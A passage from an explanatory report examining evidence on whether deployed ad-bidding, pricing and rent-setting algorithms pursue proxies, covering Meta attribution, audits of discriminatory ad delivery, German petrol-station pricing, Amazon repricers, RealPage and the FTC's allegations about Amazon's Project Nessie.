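Meta claims that advertisers in its own tests gained more than 20% in incremental conversions on average, according to Jon Loomer's *Meta Announces Incremental Conversions Attribution Setting*. There is little independent evidence. Seer Interactive's *We Tested Meta's New Incremental Attribution setting on $1M in Ad Spend*, an advertising agency's comparison from April 2025, covers six accounts and $1.05 million of spending. It has no control group and only compares the conversions Meta reports under the two settings, so it can't show whether the incremental figure is right or whether the setting produces more sales.

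A Conversion Lift trial run alongside the setting could provide that evidence. Meta charges nothing extra for these trials and bears the small loss from showing the runner-up's advert, though the advertiser still gives up sales in the control group. An outside check would also be worthwhile, because Gordon and colleagues note that Facebook disclosed a bug in November 2020 that had given advertisers incorrect results from its experiments for about a year.

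### Who gains from the error

Suppose a platform charges $10 per credited sale and pays 60 cents for each advertising slot. An advert shown to group A earns it $1.05 on average, a profit of 45 cents, while one shown to group B earns 20 cents, a loss of 40 cents. The platform therefore gains directly from advertising to group A, although adverts add more value in group B. Xu and colleagues prove that such a platform will bid on lift only if its share of the credit is proportional to the advert's share in causing the sale. The advert's share is 4.8% for group A and 75% for group B. Multiplying the attributed values of $5.25 and $1.00 by these shares gives the incremental values of 25 and 75 cents.

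Sellers of advertising space may also gain, because many bidders compete for the same likely buyers and push up the price. In the Yahoo test, the lift-based bidder avoided some of this competition and paid 2.6% to 16.5% less per advert.

An agency or marketing department also benefits if its client or employer judges it by credited sales, since $5.71 a sale looks much better than $30. The American Marketing Association's *What Policymakers Need to Know About Digital Advertising* (2020) lists frictions inside firms among the causes of poor advertising decisions. Wilbur (2023), in *Revealed Preference and Welfare Considerations in Online Advertising Markets*, argues that most advertisers' spending doesn't show that their adverts are worth the money, because incentives are misaligned and measurement is difficult. Neither source measures how much agencies gain.

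The advertiser bears the loss, but the platform's gain is limited because an advertiser that discovers the waste may cut its budget. eBay's experiments gave the company reason to do so. This risk may be why Meta pays for trials that make its adverts look less effective and sells a setting that counts fewer sales.

### What the bidder pursues

The fifth test has the best support of the five. Field experiments with real customers and real money show that when credited sales and new sales differ, the standard bidder bids for credited sales. The aim in question is the advertiser's, and the same bids work well for a platform that earns a fee on each credited sale.

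An ordinary auto-bidder mostly fails the second test, which is whether an action gets credit for its later effects. Attribution rules do count later sales, so an advert shown on Monday may get credit for a purchase on Friday, but it gets that credit whether or not it influenced the purchase. To get this credit, the bidder only has to predict who will buy this week. Unlike Q-learning, it doesn't have to work out how one advert changes what the next would earn. Some bidders adjust their multiplier to make the budget last, which requires looking ahead at spending but not at how the adverts change people.

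For the third test, an experimenter has to change what the bidder's actions lead to. Suppose the experimenter replaced the advert with a blank square, which could not persuade anyone, and left the tracking rule the same. Once the forecasts had adjusted, attributed value would fall from $1.00 to 25 cents in group B but only from $5.25 to $5.00 in group A, so the bidder would keep paying for group A. If the platform instead kept the real advert but stopped crediting it with purchases by group A, the bids for that group would fall to zero.

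A bidder that behaved like this would be pursuing credit in a goal-directed way, because showing the advert causes credit. The bidder gets credit for purchases by 10.5% of group A if it shows the advert, and for none if it doesn't. The standard forecast is therefore a good estimate of the bidder's effect on its proxy, but a bad estimate of its effect on sales.

None of these field experiments included that test of a commercial bidder. Meta's setting shows that delivery depends on what the system counts, but Meta's engineers supplied both the new target and the new model. A bidder whose forecasts never update would fail both parts of the test, because it would keep bidding for group A after the credit stopped.

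The standard ad bidder closely resembles a recommender fitted to logs. Both rank options by predicted response, and that ranking is enough to produce the harm, including the skewed delivery by race or sex that outside auditors have found. In advertising, a randomised trial can measure the gap between proxy and aim in dollars, which is much harder when the aim is a viewer's wellbeing. The bidder is therefore better evidence than the recommender of how costly a proxy can be, but not of a program that plans.

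## Outside audits of prices and adverts that track race, sex or age

Advertising platforms predict who will respond to an advert and bid accordingly, which also determines who doesn't see it. Outsiders can audit this without access to the platform's code by buying adverts, changing one feature at a time and comparing the audiences they reach. These audits have found job and housing adverts that reached heavily skewed audiences even though the advertiser had asked to reach everyone. There is less evidence on prices.

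### Sorting people without knowing their group

A pricing program can charge one race more than another without any data on customers' race. Suppose a grocer's program tries two prices for a bag of coffee that costs $3 to supply. In postcode A, which has no other shop, 60% of visitors buy at $4 and 50% buy at $5, so the higher price earns more, $1.00 per visitor against $0.60. In postcode B, which has several shops, 60% buy at $4 but only 25% at $5, so the lower price earns more. The program therefore ends up charging $5 in A and $4 in B. If the two postcodes have equal populations, and 70% of A's residents but only 30% of B's are Black, Black residents face an average price of $4.70 and everyone else $4.30.

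Predicting how users will respond to adverts can have the same effect. If men click on pictures of gyms more often than women do, a model that has learned which users click on such pictures will show a gym advert mostly to men, even if its data doesn't include users' sex.

An auction can skew an audience even when both groups are equally interested. Suppose an employer bids $10 per thousand views for everybody, men and women use the site equally, and the winner pays the runner-up's bid. Shops that sell household goods compete harder for women, so the highest rival bid varies over a wider range:

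| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rival bid (any value in the range equally likely) | $0 to $12.50 | $0 to $20 |
| Auctions the employer wins | 80% | 50% |
| Average price the employer pays | $5 | $5 |

The audience is 62% men, yet the employer's bill shows no difference, because the employer loses the expensive auctions. If women are 20% more likely to click and the platform therefore raises the bid for them to $12, the employer wins 60% of the auctions for women, and the audience is still 57% men.

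### The science-career advert

In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) found this pattern on Facebook. They worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and ran its advert in 191 countries. They asked Facebook to show it to men and women over 18. They bid at most 20 cents a click, and later raised the limit to as much as 60 cents in 29 countries.

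Men saw the advert 2.53 million times, 28% more than women, who saw it 1.98 million times. The gap was 15% among people aged 18 to 24 and peaked at 45% among those aged 35 to 44.

Lambrecht and Tucker then looked for the cause. Women who saw the advert clicked on it more often than men did (0.167% against 0.131%), so an accurate forecast of clicks would have favoured women. Women also used Facebook at least as much as men. The gap between the numbers of men and women reached didn't follow national measures of women's education, employment or equality. This last check is weak, because the measures covered at most 90 countries and Lambrecht and Tucker counted the rest as below the median.

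The cost of advertising to women fits the findings better. Facebook suggested that advertisers bid about 5 cents more for women, compared with an average suggested bid of 45 cents, and the premium was concentrated among women aged 25 to 44. A possible reason, based on data from an online retailer, is that women who clicked on its adverts were more likely than men to put something in their basket. The website paid almost exactly 12 cents a click for each sex, which is consistent with the cost explanation because the employer in the example also pays the same for both. Lambrecht and Tucker call their explanation suggestive, because they couldn't see rival bids or the auction algorithm.

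The gap also appeared in smaller American tests on Google's display network, Instagram and Twitter. Women accounted for about one in seven views on Instagram, but men there also clicked more, so predicted interest may have added to the effect of cost.

Lambrecht and Tucker tried the obvious remedy of giving each sex its own campaign and budget, but Facebook rejected the advert because its anti-discrimination rules forbid job adverts that exclude either sex. They also doubt that publishing the algorithm's code would help. A regulator who read it would find a program that keeps advertisers' costs down, and would need to know what other advertisers pay to reach women to predict who would see an advert.

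### The picture in the advert

In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested the cost explanation by running one advert with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55% men at the smallest budgets and under 45% men at the largest. According to Lambrecht and Tucker, 54% of Facebook's American users were women, so the largest budgets reached roughly the same mix of men and women as the site's American users.

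Ali and colleagues then held the budget and target audience constant and varied the advert. When the adverts had only a link and a blank image, the audience was 48% men for a bodybuilding site and 40% men for a cosmetics site. Adding a headline and text made little difference. With a picture, the bodybuilding advert's audience was over 75% men and the cosmetics advert's was over 90% women.

The skew was present from the start, before the system had much data from viewers to learn from. In another run, Ali and colleagues swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours. Within an hour the audiences had nearly reversed, although neither men nor women had noticeably changed how often they clicked.

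In one test, the researchers made five stereotypically masculine and five stereotypically feminine images 98% transparent, so that viewers saw a white square but the file still contained the picture. When the ads targeted all American users, the audience was about 60% men for the invisible masculine pictures and about 45% men for the invisible feminine ones, the same as for the visible versions. Facebook's software had evidently classified the pictures and predicted who would be interested.

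Viewers couldn't respond to a picture they couldn't see, so the skew in this test followed a forecast and can't have brought any extra response. This is close to the blank-square experiment imagined in the previous section. But the result doesn't show whether the skew would have faded once the system had enough data to correct its forecast, which the third of the five tests, on changed consequences, would require.

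Ali and colleagues also advertised eleven kinds of job, each with five stock photographs. Facebook doesn't report the race of an advert's viewers, so they built their audience from North Carolina's voter records, which do list race. They chose white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others, so that a viewer's location indicated their race. The audience for lumber jobs was over 90% men and over 70% white, while the audience for janitor jobs was over 65% women and over 75% Black. For housing adverts, the share of Black viewers ranged from 51% to over 72%.

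The job adverts ran at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, so they faced the same rival bidders, and competition can't explain why their audiences differed. The results describe only these adverts, but a real employer could easily have written similar ones. Ali and colleagues think the cosmetics result is unlikely to matter legally, unlike skews in adverts for jobs and housing, where American law prohibits discrimination.

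The standard method for such audits is now to run pairs of adverts side by side. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) used it for employment, and a later study used it for education. Both found skews that may break anti-discrimination law, according to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025).

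### Names that few people search for

A learning system needs data before it can drop a bad advert, and it collects data about small groups more slowly. Lambrecht and Tucker (2024), in *Apparent algorithmic discrimination and real-time algorithmic learning in digital search advertising*, studied the effects of this delay on Google. Latanya Sweeney had earlier found that searches for names common among Black Americans were more likely to bring up adverts for criminal background checks.

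Lambrecht and Tucker set up 865 advertising campaigns, each targeting searches for one full name, as an employer might search for an applicant. Half the first names were typical of Black Americans and half of white Americans. Every campaign used the same advert, for information about federal government jobs, and the same maximum bid. After six weeks, Google still considered 22% of the campaigns for Black names eligible to appear, but only 11% of those for white names.

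The amount of data, not searchers' tastes, explains the difference between Black and white names. The average click rate was similar, at 0.53% for Black names and 0.56% for white ones. But people search for the individual Black names less often, so the average campaign for a Black name had received 13 views, compared with 88 for a white name. Google had assigned a quality score, which partly reflects expected clicks, to 74% of the Black-name campaigns and 95% of the white-name campaigns, and every score it assigned was low. Among names with equal search volumes, the difference in eligibility between Black and white names was small and statistically insignificant.

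Searches for white names brought up the advert more often in total, so the disadvantage is in the odds for each person. Lambrecht and Tucker give the example of an algorithm that must show an advert to 100 people from each group before rejecting it. Those 100 people are a third of a group of 300, but only 3% of a group of 3,000. Their own advert was harmless, but the same delay would keep a background-check advert beside a rare name for longer than beside a common one. They had no access to Google's code and inferred the learning process from the scores and statuses that Google reports to advertisers.

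### The Meta settlement

In 2022 Meta settled allegations of discriminatory advertising with the US Department of Justice and agreed to even out the audiences of housing adverts. The settlement measures unevenness with a quantity called variance, which is not the statistician's variance:

variance = ½ × sum over groups of | group's share of this advert's views − group's baseline share |

The baseline is each group's share of the targeted users' advert views, across all advertisers, over the previous 30 days. If the baseline is half men and half women and 60% of an advert's views go to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. For housing adverts with at least 1,000 views, Meta has to keep the variance by sex at or below 10% in 91.7% of adverts, and the variance by estimated race at or below 10% in 81%.

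Meta's Variance Reduction System checks the audience while an advert runs and raises or lowers the bids for particular users. To measure the audience, Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes. The program that adjusts the bids uses a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance, but doesn't receive any individual's race or sex. If that is enough to steer an advert from one racial group towards another, an ordinary bidder with similar data could do the same unintentionally.

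Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside with 36 pairs of identical adverts, each with a budget of $20 for 24 hours. The adverts were for things like hair products, golf and universities, and one copy in each pair was labelled as housing to switch the system on. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance by race was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it.

The researchers couldn't see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average audience of the adverts with the system on. This method guarantees some agreement between those audiences and the baseline. The experiment is better evidence that the system makes the audiences of different adverts more alike.

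With the system on, adverts reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and each person reached cost 12% more. For the hair product, whose adverts otherwise reached mostly Black women, both groups being compared lost viewers in four of six pairs. The settlement's measure permits this because it counts only each group's share of views, so showing the advert less to one group can lower the variance, just as showing it more to the other can.

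The measure also counts views instead of people. In an example by Imana and colleagues, an advert that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times gets a perfect score. Meta could also meet the race target while exempting the largest 19% of adverts, which would carry 79% of all views if housing adverts vary in size as political ones do. Imana and colleagues don't show that Meta exploits either gap, but the measured loss of viewers shows that a remedy can meet its proxy target without widening access. They also tried splitting the advertising budget, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost.

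Meta has voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair advert as housing, 43–44% of its viewers were Black. When they labelled it as a job or credit advert, the share was 55–60%, not far below the 60–65% without the system. This comparison uses one advert and three audiences, but it suggests that Meta applied a weaker correction to adverts that the settlement didn't cover.

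### Price tests on Instacart

Audits of prices can use volunteers instead of adverts. In September 2025, Consumer Reports and two advocacy groups organised five tests of the grocery delivery service Instacart, described in *Same Cart Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026). In all, 437 volunteers looked up the same products at the same store at the same time and sent in screenshots. At one Seattle store, a box of crackers cost some volunteers $3.99 and others $4.89 (6abc, *Instacart responds to new report on grocery store price experiments*, 2025).

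Instacart bought Eversight, an AI price-testing company, in 2022. The purpose was to help retailers learn what customers would pay, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). Instacart announced the end of its price-testing programme on 22 December 2025. By then the Federal Trade Commission was also investigating the company, according to the headline of Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025).

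The Instacart tests are good evidence of large-scale live price experiments. They compared individual shoppers, so they aren't evidence that prices followed race, sex or age. If Instacart assigned prices at random, no group would pay more on average. Groundwork Collaborative warned that the practice could cost a family $1,200 a year, but under random assignment that would apply only to a family that kept drawing high prices.

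The risk of sorting by group is greater when a retailer uses the results of price tests than when it runs them. The grocer in the coffee example could begin by randomising prices in the same way in both postcodes, and the 40-cent gap would appear only once the program acted on what it had learned. The Instacart tests don't show whether a program or the retailers' staff drew conclusions from the results, or whether anyone used those conclusions to set prices by area.

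### Which skews depend on learning by acting

In the auction example, a single fixed bid is enough to produce the cost-driven skew, without any learning. The skew still follows the proxy, clicks per dollar, because cheaper views of equally interested people bring more clicks for the same money. The science-career advert, however, was meant to reach both sexes.

To skew delivery according to an advert's picture, the system must predict who will respond, but a model fitted to old logs could make that prediction. The results with invisible pictures suggest such a model, since Facebook's system sorted the audience before it could have learned anything from these adverts. Higher predicted response normally means more revenue for the platform, so this skew also follows the proxy, against the interests of an employer who wants applicants from everywhere.

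Only the skew between names clearly depends on learning in use, because it appears while the system is still collecting data and should disappear once there is enough. But the skew does not improve the proxy. Click rates were the same for both groups, and Google's system would presumably have dropped more of the Black-name campaigns if it had had more data. The skew is a by-product of experimenting, and the system reduces it by responding to results.

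These audits therefore support the fifth test, that a system follows its proxy when proxy and aim diverge, better than they support the third. With the platform's consent, an auditor could go further by recruiting women to click on a lumber advert at a high rate for several days. A system that learns from its own results should then begin to show the advert to more women, while one that relies on a fixed forecast would keep showing it to men.

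## What market data show about deployed pricing algorithms

Researchers who study pricing software in real markets rely mostly on records of the prices firms charged. Unlike an auditor, who can test an advertising platform by buying adverts, they can't set a shop's prices to see how its rivals respond. Firms rarely disclose which pricing technology they use (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2022, *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets*), so researchers often have to infer that from the prices too.

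### Petrol stations in Germany

The closest thing to evidence of learned collusion in a real market comes from German petrol stations. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) report that pricing software raised margins (the price minus tax and the wholesale cost of the fuel) only at stations with competitors nearby. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software.

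German stations have to report each price change within a minute, and websites publish the new price. An earlier version of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), uses these records for 16,027 stations from 2016 to 2018. The researchers looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to a rival. For each of these three measures, a statistical test picked the week that best divided the station's record into two periods. If at least two of the three weeks fell within four weeks of each other, the researchers classed the station as an adopter.

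This method found 3,323 adopters, or 21% of stations. More than half changed in the spring or summer of 2017, about when the software reportedly became widely available in Germany. Stations whose repricing frequency shifted went from six price changes a day to nine.

Some of these stations were probably misclassified as adopters. If every station had one significant break in each habit, and the breaks fell at random over the three years, about 16% of stations would qualify by coincidence. Coincidence is a poor explanation for the whole result because of the bunching in 2017, though some other event in the fuel market could also have caused that bunching. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the study's authors, report in a summary with the same title that the final version measured responses to oil-price and weather shocks instead of the size of price changes, and again found about 20% adopters.

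Adopters may also differ from other stations in ways that affect margins, such as having better managers. To account for this, Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. Head offices often help stations with new technology, and their decisions shouldn't depend on conditions at one station. A simple comparison in the 2021 version found a negligible effect on margins, so the result relies heavily on this step. If a head office changed its pricing policy when it brought in the software, the software's estimated effect would wrongly include the effect of the policy.

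In postcodes with two stations, margins rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or 38%, when both adopted algorithmic pricing. Prices rose by 4 cents a litre, or two euros on a 50-litre tank. When only one station adopted, margins didn't change significantly. Only about 100 of the roughly 1,300 two-station markets ever had two adopters, so the margin estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 5.5 cents. For markets with two or three stations, Clark and Ershov report a rise of almost 40%, while MSI (2024), a Marketing Science Institute notice of a talk by Ershov, reports 30%.

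In the 2021 version, margins rose by a statistically significant 0.9 cents at stations with local competitors and by 0.3 cents at stations without them, which was not significant. The difference between the two increases is within the margin of error, which weakens the comparison. Clark and Ershov say that the final version found a much stronger effect in markets with competing stations, but they give no figures for the comparison.

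### The slow rise and the quick replies

The 2021 version also tracks markets after both stations had adopted. In this table, "undercutting" means the station that usually charged more was cheaper that day. This happened on about 10% of days in markets without adopters.

| Time since both adopted | Change in margin, cents per litre (95% confidence interval) | Change in chance of matching a rival's cut within five minutes | Change in share of days with undercutting |
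|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | 0.6 (−0.2 to 1.4) | +6 points | −3 points |
| 7 to 12 months | 1.2 (0.0 to 2.4) | +8 points | −6 points |
| Over a year | 3.9 (0.4 to 7.4) | +23 points | −21 points |

Assad and colleagues conclude that the programs learned from each other's responses that undercutting is unprofitable, because the rival always cuts its price too. The pattern fits that account, but the last row is only a rough guide, because undercutting can't fall by 21 points from 10%, and only markets where both stations adopted the programs by the end of 2017 had a full year of data after adoption.

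The faster responses are partly a product of the method, because the study used a change in response time as one sign of adoption. But that doesn't explain why stations became quicker to follow price cuts and not price rises. This difference also counts against the idea that both stations were just reacting to the same news about wholesale costs, which should speed up their responses in both directions.

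A fixed rule could produce the same asymmetry. In 2015 Shell promised its loyalty-card holders that each station would match the lowest price among the ten nearest stations within 30 minutes. Earlier studies found that average petrol prices rose soon afterwards. Assad and colleagues' main findings didn't change when they excluded Shell stations and those stations' direct competitors, but other stations' software could have contained a similar rule.

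Nobody outside the firms knows how the software learned, if it did. The most detailed public description comes from the Danish vendor a2i Systems. Its program collects prices, sales and traffic data, uses a neural network to relate them to outcomes, and then sets prices. The description mentions no deliberate price experiments. Assad and colleagues think it sounds closer to a program that learns passively from past responses than to Q-learning. a2i also told them it had never operated in Germany. Clark and Ershov state that many such programs use reinforcement learning, but acknowledge that vendors reveal little. They also can't tell whether competing stations bought the same program. If they did, the common supplier might have coordinated their prices.

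### Comparing a year with a simulation

Assad and colleagues take the delay before margins rose as a sign of learning, because the programs that Calvano and colleagues simulated also took a long time to reach high prices. Profits in those simulations hardly changed for the first 500,000 periods. Assad and colleagues report that Calvano and colleagues equated this to at least a year, assuming that each period lasts a few minutes.

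The German stations changed their prices far less often than that. At nine prices a day, 500,000 periods would take about 150 years. In one year a station sets around 3,300 prices, enough to try each entry in the simulated programs' table about once. A program could keep the same price for several short periods and count each as a separate trial, but Frick notes that a period has to last long enough for customers to respond and for their response to affect profits. A few minutes of sales at one petrol station are weak evidence of whether a price is good.

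Several explanations could narrow the gap:

- **Earlier training.** Clark and Ershov describe programs that train on historical prices and sales before they go live. Assad and colleagues suggest that convergence could still take up to a year after such training, which would match the data. But records from before adoption mostly show how a rival's staff set prices, not how its software would.
- **Faster learning methods.** Frick's soft actor-critic agents needed 50,000 periods instead of about a million, partly because each result also changes their estimates for similar prices. At nine prices a day that is still 15 years.
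- **Shared experience.** A vendor could combine results from hundreds of stations, so that each one learns from the others' prices. This would shorten the wait considerably, but there is no public evidence that vendors in Germany did it.
- **Something other than Q-learning.** Managers may have adjusted the software's settings over time, or the vendor may have improved its rules. One vendor says that 80–90% of station owners leave its default operation alone, which makes the first possibility less likely, at least for that product.

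Human managers have also taken a long time to establish high prices, and Assad and colleagues cite vitamin producers, Canadian bread makers and Australian petrol retailers as examples. They argue that programs that had merely failed to learn to compete would start with high margins, which might then fall. But in simulations by Hansen and colleagues, programs with a shared error moved towards the high price over time. The delay is therefore weak evidence of any particular kind of learning, and the mismatch in speed gives reason to doubt that these stations repeated what Q-learning does in simulations.

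### Faster repricing without collusion

Pricing software can raise prices without learning if one firm reprices faster than another. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show this with a model based on the behaviour of online retailers. They use hourly prices of over-the-counter drugs at five large retailers, and in the online appendix they list more than three million observations for allergy brands such as Claritin and Zyrtec. Each retailer changed its prices at regular intervals, which differed between retailers. In the 2021 version of the paper, they report that the faster retailers appeared to follow rules based on rivals' prices.

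The two-firm market used earlier to explain shared errors shows how this works. If both firms set prices at the same time, they charge 0.667 and earn 0.444 each. Now suppose that one firm sets its price once a week, while the other reprices every hour and always picks the price that earns it the most at that moment:

fast firm's price = 0.5 + 0.25 × slow firm's price

The slow firm knows that if it charges more, the fast firm will soon charge more too, so it loses fewer customers than it otherwise would. Its best price is now 0.714. The fast firm responds with 0.679, and both earn more than before (0.446 for the slow firm and 0.460 for the fast one). Neither firm threatens or punishes the other. If the fast firm instead matched the slow firm's price, the slow firm would do best to charge 1, the price that maximises their joint profit.

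In such a market, the software doesn't need to pursue profit itself, because the people who choose the slow firm's price and the fast firm's rule can do all the anticipating. MacKay (2022) says in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* that the features responsible are already standard at large online retailers, including Amazon and Walmart.com.

Hourly records give strong, direct evidence of different repricing speeds. The evidence for fixed rules is less direct, because a rule written by a person and one learned by a program can produce the same prices for months. Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms* notes that the rules may be fixed or change through machine learning or human intervention. The model doesn't seem to explain the German results. It predicts the largest price increases where firms' technology differs most, but Assad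 and colleagues found no significant change in a station's margins when only its rival adopted the software.

### Amazon repricers that raise prices on purpose

More is known about the programs in Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, which studies repricing tools. The data come from a company that runs these tools for Amazon sellers, so they show when a seller switched a tool on and what kind of rule it followed. Most of these rules are simple, and the tools don't learn them by experiment.

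At first, firms that began using a repricing tool cut their prices by 16.93%, and market prices fell by 9.67%. This is what one would expect from a rule that slightly undercuts the cheapest competitor to win the Buy Box. If two sellers use such a rule, their prices fall until one reaches its minimum price.

Repricing companies then developed "resetting" strategies to avoid such price wars. Suppose two sellers each undercut the other by a cent, but only the first jumps back to $20 whenever it would have to go below $15. When it does, the second raises its price to $19.99, and they start undercutting each other again. The average price is about $17.50, even if both sellers could still make a profit at $12.

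In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, competitors' prices and market prices both eventually rose by 11.4% after a seller adopted a resetting strategy. The two estimates come from different sets of products, but a market that had both average changes would end up less than 1% above its starting price (0.903 × 1.114 = 1.006). Musolff's model suggests that prices could rise much further, with the average price over a cycle reaching the monopoly price. But price cycles were still relatively rare in the data, even among products with at least one seller using a repricing tool.

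The resets change what rivals do, as intended. But repricing companies noticed the price wars and devised the resets as a remedy, and sellers chose to switch them on, so the goal-directed part of this system is mostly human. A resetting rule would keep raising its price at the same point even if rivals stopped following, until someone changed the rule.

### Rent-setting software

Software that recommends rents can also pool information from competing landlords. The Roosevelt Institute's *Algorithmic Price Fixing and Housing Justice*, citing investigative reporting, says that RealPage's YieldStar collects occupancy rates, lease renewals and the rents other participating landlords charge, then recommends a rent for each flat. Critics and litigants allege that this works like coordinated pricing. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) estimates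 that nearly one in four American multifamily rentals uses a RealPage pricing algorithm.

In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) hand-collected records of which management companies had adopted pricing software and combined them with data on rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019. Adoption is therefore better documented here than at the German petrol stations. Adopters' rents were lower in downturns and higher in recoveries, as one would expect from software that responds faster to the market. According to an earlier abstract of the paper, markets where more landlords used the software also had higher rents and lower occupancy during recoveries.

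Higher rents in a recovery could come from better forecasts alone. To look for coordination, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how tenants choose between buildings and compared theories of how landlords set rents. Landlords that maximise joint profit charge more than competing landlords because they count the profit a neighbour gains when tenants leave for its building. The data fitted joint profit maximisation among users of the same software better than competition, with an average rent increase of $25 a month per flat across 4.2 million flats, or about $1.3 billion a year.

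The figure may be modest partly because most flats are already occupied. If a landlord raises the rent and ten tenants look elsewhere, a neighbour with three empty flats can take only three of them. Landlords then have less to gain from coordinating, according to a commentary published by PYMNTS.

Pooled data can also change rents when landlords act independently, without maximising joint profit. A landlord that sees only its own empty flats may think demand is weak and cut its rent, even though data from other buildings would show that demand is strong. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, a preliminary draft by Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), notes this possibility and sets out to separate it from collusion. The earlier test compares particular theories, so its result depends on whether they include the right one. It also does not show how the software arrived at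 its recommendations. A program could raise joint profit because its designers built it to do so, because it uses other users' rents as a guide, or because it learned from the results of its own recommendations.

### Cuts that never happen

Price records show what firms did, but showing that an algorithm has learned to punish a rival's price cuts requires knowing how it would have responded to one. If the threat of punishment works perfectly, no firm cuts its price, and the records contain no punishment to study. The cuts that do appear usually have a cause, such as a fall in wholesale costs, that may also lead the rival to cut its price.

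A petrol chain could solve this problem by running a forced-deviation test in a live market, cutting prices at randomly chosen stations and times and then watching its competitors. An accident at a repricing company provided a similar test for price rises. Its overloaded system sometimes failed to carry out scheduled resets on Amazon, for reasons mostly unrelated to the product. Competitors charged about 1% more on days when the reset went ahead, so they were responding to the reset itself and not just to a change in demand.

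Even a random price cut would show only how the software responded, not whether it was following a learned policy or a price-matching rule. To tell which, an investigator would have to either change what the software's prices earned and see whether it adapted, or find out what it was set to maximise and whether it updated from its own results. Firms hold that information, and outsiders seldom see any of it except through litigation, as with Amazon's Project Nessie.

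## What court documents reveal about Amazon's and Google's programs

In an American antitrust case, the government can demand a company's emails, planning documents and internal estimates. Unlike price records, the documents that become public can show why people built a program and what they thought it earned. But a complaint contains only one side's allegations, some of which the company may admit or a court may later find true. Most of the public information about Amazon's Project Nessie and Google's Project Bernanke still consists of allegations.

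### Project Nessie

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and 17 states sued Amazon in 2023. The public version of the FTC's *Complaint* (2023) alleges that Amazon began testing in the early 2010s whether other online stores' pricing software followed its own prices. In many cases the other stores matched an increase. Amazon then built Nessie, which allegedly worked in three steps:

1. For each product, it predicted how likely the store with the lowest price was to follow an increase by Amazon.
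2. It raised Amazon's price on the products where this was most likely.
3. Once the other store had followed, Amazon kept the higher price.

Other stores often took a while to react, and until they did, Amazon could be more expensive. The FTC says Amazon accepted this risk if the others followed at least 20% of the time. An invented example shows why such a low rate can be enough. Suppose Amazon sells 100 units of a product each week at a profit of $2 each, then raises the price by a dollar. If competitors follow, Amazon sells 95 units and earns $285 instead of $200. If they don't, it sells 60 units and earns $180. With a 20% chance of being followed, the average gain in the first week is 0.2 × 85 − 0.8 × 20, or $1. Most of the gain comes later, because a successful increase keeps earning an extra $85 a week, while Amazon can reverse an unsuccessful one.

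The FTC writes in one passage of its complaint that Amazon began using Nessie in 2014, and in another that Amazon used it from 2015 to 2019. According to the FTC, Nessie set the prices of more than 8 million items in April 2018 alone, for which customers paid almost $194 million. The FTC also reports Amazon's estimates of the extra profit: $363 million in 2015, $334 million in 2018, and more than $1 billion in total from 2016 to 2018. The higher prices reduced Amazon's sales revenue in 2015, even though its profit rose.

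The public complaint doesn't explain how Amazon made these estimates, and they are hard to reconcile with the April figure. If April was a typical month, customers spent about $2.3 billion at Nessie's prices in 2018, and the estimated extra profit was about 14% of that. Prices would have had to rise by at least 17% on average to produce that much profit. Perhaps customers spent less than usual at Nessie's prices in April. Amazon also rotated the products on which it used Nessie, so the estimate may include sales at prices that stayed high after Amazon stopped using Nessie on those products.

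Amazon allegedly switched Nessie on and off at least eight times between 2015 and 2019. It paused the program during the Christmas shopping season and Prime Day, its annual sale, when the press and shoppers were paying more attention. In January 2017 it used Nessie on twice as many products as before the holidays, to make up for the profit lost during the pause. Later that year it expanded the program again to help close an expected $450 million shortfall in operating profit. The FTC attributes the last pause, in 2019, to scrutiny from regulators, including its own investigation. The FTC also says that Doug Herrington, the head of Amazon's stores, asked in January 2022 about turning Nessie back on.

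These pauses resemble an experiment, but they coincided with unusual shopping periods, so a change in rivals' prices could have had other causes. The rotation of products might be more informative. If Amazon chose some of the products at random, its records could show how much Nessie raised other stores' prices.

### Amazon's price-matching rule

Nessie was an exception to another algorithm that Amazon uses to price the products it sells itself. The FTC says Jeff Wilke, the former head of Amazon's consumer business, designed this algorithm to discourage other stores from cutting prices. Amazon never cuts its price first, but it matches any change in the lowest price at the stores it monitors, to the penny. A store that offers a discount therefore wins few customers from Amazon and earns less on each sale. Wilke allegedly predicted that "prices will go up" as a result.

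The FTC gives the example of Walmart, which in 2017 offered discounts to online shoppers who collected their orders from a store. Amazon concluded in a planning document that price matching had made the discounts less worthwhile for Walmart and would probably deter it from extending them. Walmart may have had other reasons for not extending them.

If the allegation is right, Amazon's rule poses the kind of threat researchers have looked for in simulated Q-learners, except that a person designed it. The rule itself doesn't pursue profit, because Amazon allegedly raises its price when the lowest price rises, without checking whether it would earn more by staying cheaper. Like any fixed rule, it would fail the third of the five tests, on changed consequences.

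The FTC includes price matching in its claim that Amazon illegally maintains a monopoly, and challenges Nessie in a separate claim of unfair competition.

### Amazon's defence and the coming trial

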